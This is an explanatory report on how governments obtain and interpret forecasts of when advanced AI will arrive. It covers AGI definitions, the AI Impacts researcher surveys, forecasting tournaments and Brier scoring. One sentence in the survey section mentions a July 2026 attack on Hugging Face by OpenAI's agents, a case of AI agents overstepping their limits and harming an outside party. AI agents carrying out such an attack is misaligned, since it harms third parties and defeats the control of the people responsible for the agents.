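# How policymakers learn from experts when advanced AI might arrive

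## What governments want to date, and why the date matters

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Governments want these estimates, known in the field as timelines, because laws, budgets and safeguards take years to prepare. Officials get them from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels and tournaments, measured trends, government institutes that test AI systems, expert panels that report to governments, testimony by individual experts, and scenario exercises.

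The European Union's AI Act illustrates the problem. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026. Five weeks before that date, it postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put human-level AI two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050, assuming that it arrives this century at all. The last of the European rules would start at about the time human-level AI arrives on Hassabis's forecast, but 22 years before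 it on the experts' median forecast.

Part of that gap is no disagreement at all, because Hassabis and the panel were dating different things.

### What counts as advanced AI

The loosest term is *more robust AI*, meaning AI that does a wide range of demanding work reliably in real conditions, not only in tests. Hassabis described some of the ways models fall short of this in an April 2026 interview, summarised by Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Models do not keep learning from new experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they can solve a hard mathematics problem and then make a basic logical mistake.

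*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts. There is still no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI reaches AGI when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead ask whether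 a system matches a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57%, with the worst deficits in long-term memory.

Surveys of researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the term inconsistently. Its summary defines HLMI as outperforming humans at every task, but two chapters later it is defined as doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

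To illustrate the differences, suppose a company sells software that outperforms 19 out of 20 professionals in every desk job. The software has no body and keeps no memory between assignments, and running it costs ten times as much as employing the person it would replace.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the invented system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Arguable: it depends on how much physical work "most" takes in |
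| HLMI (survey wording) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | No: it has no body and costs too much |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No: it has the skill but fails on cost |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | No: it fails on long-term memory |
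| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft test | Can generate $100 billion in profits | Doubtful at that price |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | No |

If the running cost fell by half, the system would meet the panel's definition without becoming any more capable. A much narrower product that sold extremely well could pass the profit test but none of the others.

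In Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), the annual defence authorisation act, the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, and to report by 31 January 2027. The section does not define AGI. An earlier bill for much the same committee, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined it as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee will have to choose a definition before it can use any forecast, and the choice matters because rewording a question can move survey answers by decades.

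### Three dates for one technology

Suppose the committee does settle on a definition. "When?" still has at least three answers, which Sarma and colleagues separate as stages:

- A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- The capability goes into widely used products or workflows.
- It begins to have measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

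The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The usual reply is that software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. They add that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is good evidence about the second stage, but I would not rely on it for the third, because it counts people who have tried the tool, and the factories' long delay came after adoption had begun.

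An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. An official who averages the two dates does not get an estimate for either stage.

Each policy is tied to one of the three dates. Safeguards against the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology must be ready by the first, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. Such a capability may also come well before AGI, however AGI is defined. Retraining schemes can follow the third, when ministries can observe the effects in labour statistics. The first date is also the hardest for a government to identify, because a developer may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons, and laboratory tests may not settle whether a system has a broad capability.

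### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives probabilities for a range of dates. For example, a hypothetical forecast made at the start of 2027 might give a 10% chance that the first AGI will exist by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2070. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10%. Subtraction gives the chance for each period: 10% for 2027–2028, 40% for 2029–2035, 40% for 2036–2070, and 10% for later or never.

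The median is 2035, the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. (For a group, "median" usually means the middle answer among its members, which leaves out how far apart they are.) Newspapers and briefings tend to quote the median alone, without showing how the probability is spread over time. Here, half of it falls within the first nine years and the rest is spread over the next 35 years and beyond. The chance is nearly 6 percentage points a year in 2029–2035, then drops to about 1 point a year. A second forecaster, almost certain of a date between 2033 and 2037, could report the same median but put the chance by 2028 close to zero.

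The median also moves later if 2028 ends without AGI, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster drops the 10% assigned to the first two years and rescales the remaining 90% to total 100%. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median moves from 2035 to about 2039. This change does not show that progress has slowed or that the forecaster was wrong, though an official who hears the two dates in successive briefings might conclude either.

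For many decisions, a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives early matters more than the median date. If a safeguard costs 4 units of money and being caught without it would cost 100, a 10% chance of needing it by 2028 means that it averts an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, so it is worth buying, provided that it works. In general, preparing is worthwhile when the probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss averted (here 4%), whatever the median date. Defence planners already reason similarly and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

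The weak point is the 10% figure. If the true figure were 3%, the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile, and it is doubtful that anyone can tell 3% from 10% for an event without precedent. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and for AGI there are none. The forecast also allows for late arrival, so a ministry that stopped training translators because of the 2035 median would run a 50% risk of acting too early and a 10% risk of acting at least 35 years too early.

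### Forecasts with an "if" in them

An unconditional forecast gives the chance that something happens by a date, while a conditional forecast gives that chance assuming something else is true. People can easily leave out the assumption when they repeat the forecast. The 2050 figure above is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

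Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is about 2057, about seven years after the date people quote. The result is approximate because each input is the panel's middle answer to a separate question, and these answers do not combine exactly.

Many forecasts also assume, without saying so, that investment in AI will continue. Sarma and colleagues are unusually open that their own analysis mostly assumes this too, and they list developments that could prove the assumption wrong, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash.

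Surveys can also be designed specifically to collect conditional forecasts. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and with what effects on society, if certain hypothetical events took place. For a government, the most useful condition would be its own action. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change that chance. A pair of forecasts, one with the policy and one without, would be more informative.

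### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between deciding on a policy and having it in force. Combined with a forecast, it gives the chance that the technology arrives before the policy takes effect. Under the invented forecast used earlier, if an official decides at the start of 2027 on a policy with a four-year lead time, the chance that AGI arrives first is about 21%. The chance is 51% for a ten-year project and between 1% and 2% for a hire that takes a hundred days.

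Hiring is the quick option on average, but some posts stay empty for years. The average US federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and the OPM, the federal personnel office, wants to bring that under 80. That average leaves out posts that nobody fills. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division received authority to hire ten people in 2023, but seven of the posts were still empty about three years later, in February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials told Congress's watchdog that they were unlikely to fill those seven during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

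Legislation is slower, even when legislators hurry. The European Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The package took seven months, although its most urgent part was a change of dates and the Council says legislators treated it with "utmost priority".

The delay was largely due to a third kind of lead time, the time needed to write technical standards. A law can require a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, but companies need a detailed standard to know how to show that it is. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Several of the standards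 still may not be ready until April 2027, and the Commission has been drafting fallback guidelines, as CADE reports in *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Commission first proposed that the obligations begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready (IAPP's *A view from Brussels*), but legislators chose fixed dates. Under either approach the delays accumulate, because the standards bodies need the text of the law before they can finish, and companies need the standards before they can comply.

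A government that wants large AI data centres on its own territory needs generating capacity, transmission lines and a grid connection, each of which requires its own permits, equipment orders and construction. If it builds for an early date and AI arrives later, it may pay for idle plant, but if it waits until the demand is obvious, it still has the whole construction period ahead of it. Congress included infrastructure among the subjects that the Pentagon's steering committee must study.

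## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The figure people usually quote from these surveys is the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of being feasible. It was 2061 in the first survey and 2042 in the latest.

### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts emails researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it emailed researchers from six venues at 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It paid respondents, and 2,778 people (15%) replied, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

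*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method and covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task except those where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them, so their answers estimate when the capability will first exist. They also assume that science continues without major disruption.

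Each respondent then supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts collects them in one of two ways, which it assigns at random:

- With *fixed probabilities*, the respondent says how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
- With *fixed years*, the respondent gives the chance of HLMI within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This family of curves has only two adjustable numbers, so the fitted curve usually passes near the points rather than exactly through them. Every such curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

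Finally, they average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast for N respondents is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 45% and 10% chance by 2047. The average is 50%, so the headline is 2047, although none of the three would name that year as their own median. The advantage of averaging probabilities is that one respondent who expects to wait a thousand years cannot drag the date out by centuries, as would happen if AI Impacts averaged dates.

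The two groups gave different forecasts, although a consistent person would describe the same curve under either form of the question. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (about 2040), while those given fixed years put it 34 years away (about 2057). AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Perhaps a list of years that runs to 50 makes distant dates seem ordinary. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. It would have been about seven years earlier with only the fixed-probabilities form, or ten years later with only the fixed-years form.

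### Four surveys in eight years

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for HLMI and for "full automation of labor", a second question about the same sort of technology. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

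| Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Other surveys are harder to compare with the series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also uses the initials HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". That definition is much easier to meet, because machines need only beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

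In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty.

Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the answers were 21 months old before anyone outside could use them. In July 2025, a forum user asked for something newer than the 2023 figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they were not published for another 14 months.

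The 21-month delay before publication is longer than the interval between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, 14 months apart, it moved another five years earlier, to 2042. An official reading the 2042 figure therefore does not know what the same researchers would say now. Extrapolating from the earlier changes is not a reliable way to find out, because the slower rate would have put the date at about 2034 or 2035 by the time of publication, while the faster rate would have put it in the past.

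The delay has already affected advice to governments. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, used 2047 as the most recent large-scale survey result, although AI Impacts had collected newer answers more than a year earlier. The Pentagon's steering committee must report by the end of January 2027. If it relied on the fourth survey, the answers would be about 25 months old by then.

News coverage can make survey answers seem more recent than they are. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the calls in September to slow AI development, then presented the fourth survey as a wider sample of opinion. The respondents had answered 19 months before the attack. The article gives the survey's date, but a hurried reader could easily take the figures for a response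 to those events.

### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

In 2023, the combined forecast put full automation of labor 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Full automation means that for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. It should come no later than HLMI, or at most slightly after it, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over.

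AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions. Sarma and colleagues, in passing, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a long delay, but it does not match the questionnaire.

Chance is not a good explanation either, because the gap has exceeded fifty years in all four surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but point to two differences between the questions.

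One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates for full automation. If the HLMI forecast reaches 80% by 2116, this would explain the whole gap between that and the 50% forecast for full automation only if respondents saw about a 38% chance of a disruption that prevents automation (0.80 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50). Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it seems unlikely that the average respondent is.

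The other difference is the order of the questions, which I find a more convincing explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. By the time they reached "all occupations", they had a specific, hard-to-automate occupation in mind. The people who answered about HLMI had not been prepared in this way and may have pictured a typical task. A future survey could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

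Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it, then projected when it would reach that level if progress continued at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because one area of AI reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than machines doing everything.

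An official who quotes only the HLMI date is therefore choosing one side of an unexplained disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, pools the answers on tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single year. That range is too wide to plan around, but it represents what the researchers said more fairly. Pooling does not settle which question they understood better.

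### Why the date moved by 13 years

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but researchers from these venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the change in who was invited probably does not explain the shift. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents given fixed probabilities and found p = 0.0001, meaning that so large a difference would be very rare if opinion had stayed the same. The wording effect cannot explain the shift either, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time. Even the form that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

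The remaining explanation is that researchers' opinions actually changed, and several events could have caused this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, two public letters warned about AI risks, and governments began to discuss regulation.

The forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI, but this doesn't rule out a response to technical progress. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay. On average their dates moved only one year earlier, and eleven moved later. But researchers expected these tasks much sooner than HLMI, so a one-year shift was a larger share of the remaining wait. If a task's date moves from 2030 to 2029 between the two surveys, the wait falls from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.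 Researchers could have made a fairly similar proportional adjustment to both, even though the HLMI date moved by many more years.

The longer record suggests that researchers were not steadily updating their forecasts as AI progressed. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Respondents also gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three surveys. ChatGPT and the public debate seem to have made many researchers reconsider a question they had thought little about. The further move to 2042 suggests that this was more than a brief reaction, but the surveys cannot separate the effect of better technology from that of greater attention.

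### Who replies

In the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 replies. Non-response bias arises when the people who reply hold different views from those who do not. Suppose the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 50%, but the 90% who did not reply would have said 35%. The average for everyone invited would be 36.5%, and the median date would fall after 2042.

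Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This check is useful because some groups differ in their forecasts. In the first three surveys, for example, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. But the check works only for traits that can be looked up without a reply, so it can't show whether researchers who didn't respond have different views on AI timelines.

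Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard University, audience members estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median was about 50%, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who attend such an event are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Self-selection was a milder problem in an earlier survey of AI timelines by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference on AGI, and that group also had the highest response rate, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

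AI Impacts avoids this by inviting people based on their publications. But Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Those staff may see things differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. If company researchers also expect advanced AI sooner, a survey that included more of them would give an earlier date. That date would not necessarily be more accurate, because company staff have better access to unreleased systems but also a financial interest in their success.

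### A poll of 103 researchers

A poll by the news site Cybernews is less useful to officials because its method was less careful. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Respondents had to have published or contributed to papers on AI, but these could be preprints that no other specialist had reviewed. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

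The first percentage represents 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, and there is no reason to assume that respondents to an online poll are a random sample. The sample is too small to justify reporting percentages to decimal places.

The answers are also hard to interpret. Only 20 people said current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three of the 23 who think it already exists did not choose that answer. They may believe the breakthrough has already happened, or they may have read the questions carelessly. Altogether, 66% said AGI exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% said this and also said it needs a breakthrough. A briefing that used the 52.4% as evidence that AGI is far away would misrepresent those respondents.

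Comparing the Cybernews poll with the AI Impacts surveys does not show that researchers' timelines have become much shorter. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That is much easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it leaves out physical work and cost.

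The same problem affects other questions in the poll. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40% of respondents wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of campaigners. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 34% had preferred a slower pace. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of 2026, but a single poll cannot show a trend, and the two surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

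### The older record, and what surveys are good for

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades, and Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have studied their record. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala on a recurring pattern of predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away. Someone following this pattern would have expected it by about 1990 if asked in 1970, and by about 2010 if asked in 1990.

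The AI Impacts surveys have not followed that pattern so far. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, although only eight years had passed. A sceptic could answer that the last two results, 24 and 18 years, have merely reached the traditional range. The next surveys will help to settle this. If respondents in 2030 still expect HLMI in about 18 years, the old pattern will have returned.

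Past failures show that expertise in building AI does not guarantee skill in predicting when it will arrive, though they do not show that the current forecasts are wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and describe the answers as one piece of evidence among several, not a reliable guide to the truth. The forecasts are also hard to score, because a task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a lab could.

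Critics have been harsher, particularly about the survey's findings on extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* challenged. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different ways in 2023 and got similar answers, with medians of 5% on three questions and 10% on the other. This is a reasonable defence of those results against the charge that they depend on wording, but it does not apply to the forecast dates, which differed by 69 years when the wording changed. A commenter in the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that the low response rate of 15% does not seriously undermine the conclusions. That argument is more persuasive for a broad claim, such as that researchers disagree widely, than for a particular year.

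The extent of the disagreement is probably the most useful thing an official can learn from the surveys. In the reanalysis of the 2023 data, a quarter of researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrower confidence band around the 2023 forecast to the larger sample, so it does not mean that researchers had begun to agree. On this evidence, an official can reject both the claim that "the experts" expect human-level AI within twenty years and the claim that no serious researcher does. Neither the researchers who expect it early nor those who expect it late have yet shown that their dates are more accurate. Finding out who forecasts well requires repeatedly asking the same people questions with checkable answers, as forecasting panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's do.

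## Forecasting panels, tournaments and government prediction platforms

Forecasting tournaments, like some surveys, collect probabilities from participants, but they also test those probabilities against what happens. The organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a known date, let participants revise their forecasts as news comes in, and score everyone once the answer is known. After enough questions, officials can see whose forecasts have been accurate.

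### How scoring works

The usual measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.04 and 0.36. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

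The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is p but reports q, their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A person who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Without the squaring, the same person would expect a better score from claiming certainty (0.30) than from answering honestly (0.42).

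A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a forecaster who gave a 20% chance to something that then happened may have been exactly right. Average scores can also mislead, because forecasters who choose easy questions will score well. Some platforms therefore rank people by a relative Brier score, which compares them with others who answered the same questions.

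### From intelligence tournaments to government platforms

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for large forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. They included Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams competed to predict geopolitical events, and the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Philip Tetlock, who co-led a team in the first, is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, the tournaments showed that pooling many people's forecasts improved accuracy and that basic training against common errors of judgement improved it further.

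The U.S. intelligence community sponsored crowd forecasting research from 2010 to 2020 but struggled to use the results in its analysis, as *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) recounts. The Federation of American Scientists mainly blames internal politics, but it also faults the questions. IARPA wanted to measure how accurate a crowd could be, so it needed many questions that were quick to write and easy to settle, and it gave up policy relevance to get them. The Federation proposes that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

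Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argued in remarks published by the National Academies that another obstacle is the lack of a numerical measure of accuracy, without which agencies cannot judge whether a new analytic method or training course is useful. In 2022 the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try a crowd platform again, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). Four years later, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) was still making the case for forecasting to analysts, presenting it as a supplement to their existing methods.

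AI was a main subject of Foretell, a pilot forecasting platform outside the agencies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran in 2020. It was built on three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations. In the first, the two countries kept a tense balance; in the second, tensions eased as the industry grew worldwide; in the third, globalisation broke down and AI became increasingly national. Crowds do badly with questions that large, so the Center split the scenarios into short-range questions, as Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes. The University of Maryland ran Foretell's successor, INFER, from 2022 until RAND took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

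One of RAND's AI questions, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027. The largest known model at the time had used about half that. RAND would accept the developer's statement first, then an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, and would consult experts if neither was available. In December 2025 the crowd gave an 81% chance that a US organisation would do it and 55% that a non-US one would, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The question has a clear answer, and the non-US figure could help an official who works on export controls. The question is much less informative about when AI will do demanding work reliably, because computing power is an input to AI and its link to real-world ability is uncertain.

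INFER listed the intelligence community and the Departments of Defense and State among the bodies it supported. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that RAND researchers compared the crowd's forecasts on Chinese chipmaking tools with those of RAND's own analysts, and that an unnamed US government body collected predictions on security risks, including China's AI technology. The overview does not describe any decision that a forecast changed.

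The programme has ended, and its website is now a read-only archive. It records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, of which 298 were scored, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme closed before the deadline of its question about 10²⁷ operations. Any platform that depends on continued sponsorship has this practical weakness, because long-range questions are useful only if someone can still score them at the deadline.

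The British government launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff used it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a fall in covid rates. Within about a year, 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER and Cosmic Bazaar also agreed to ask identical questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, which let each compare forecasters inside government with a mostly public crowd (INFER, 2023). It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running in 2026.

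### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and wrote arguments intended to persuade one another. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress:

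| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters get a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. The forecasters' four errors are less damning together than they look, because all four stemmed from the same rapid improvement in language models and so were closer to one large misjudgement than four separate ones.

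Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected that by 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and that machines would be capturing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were.

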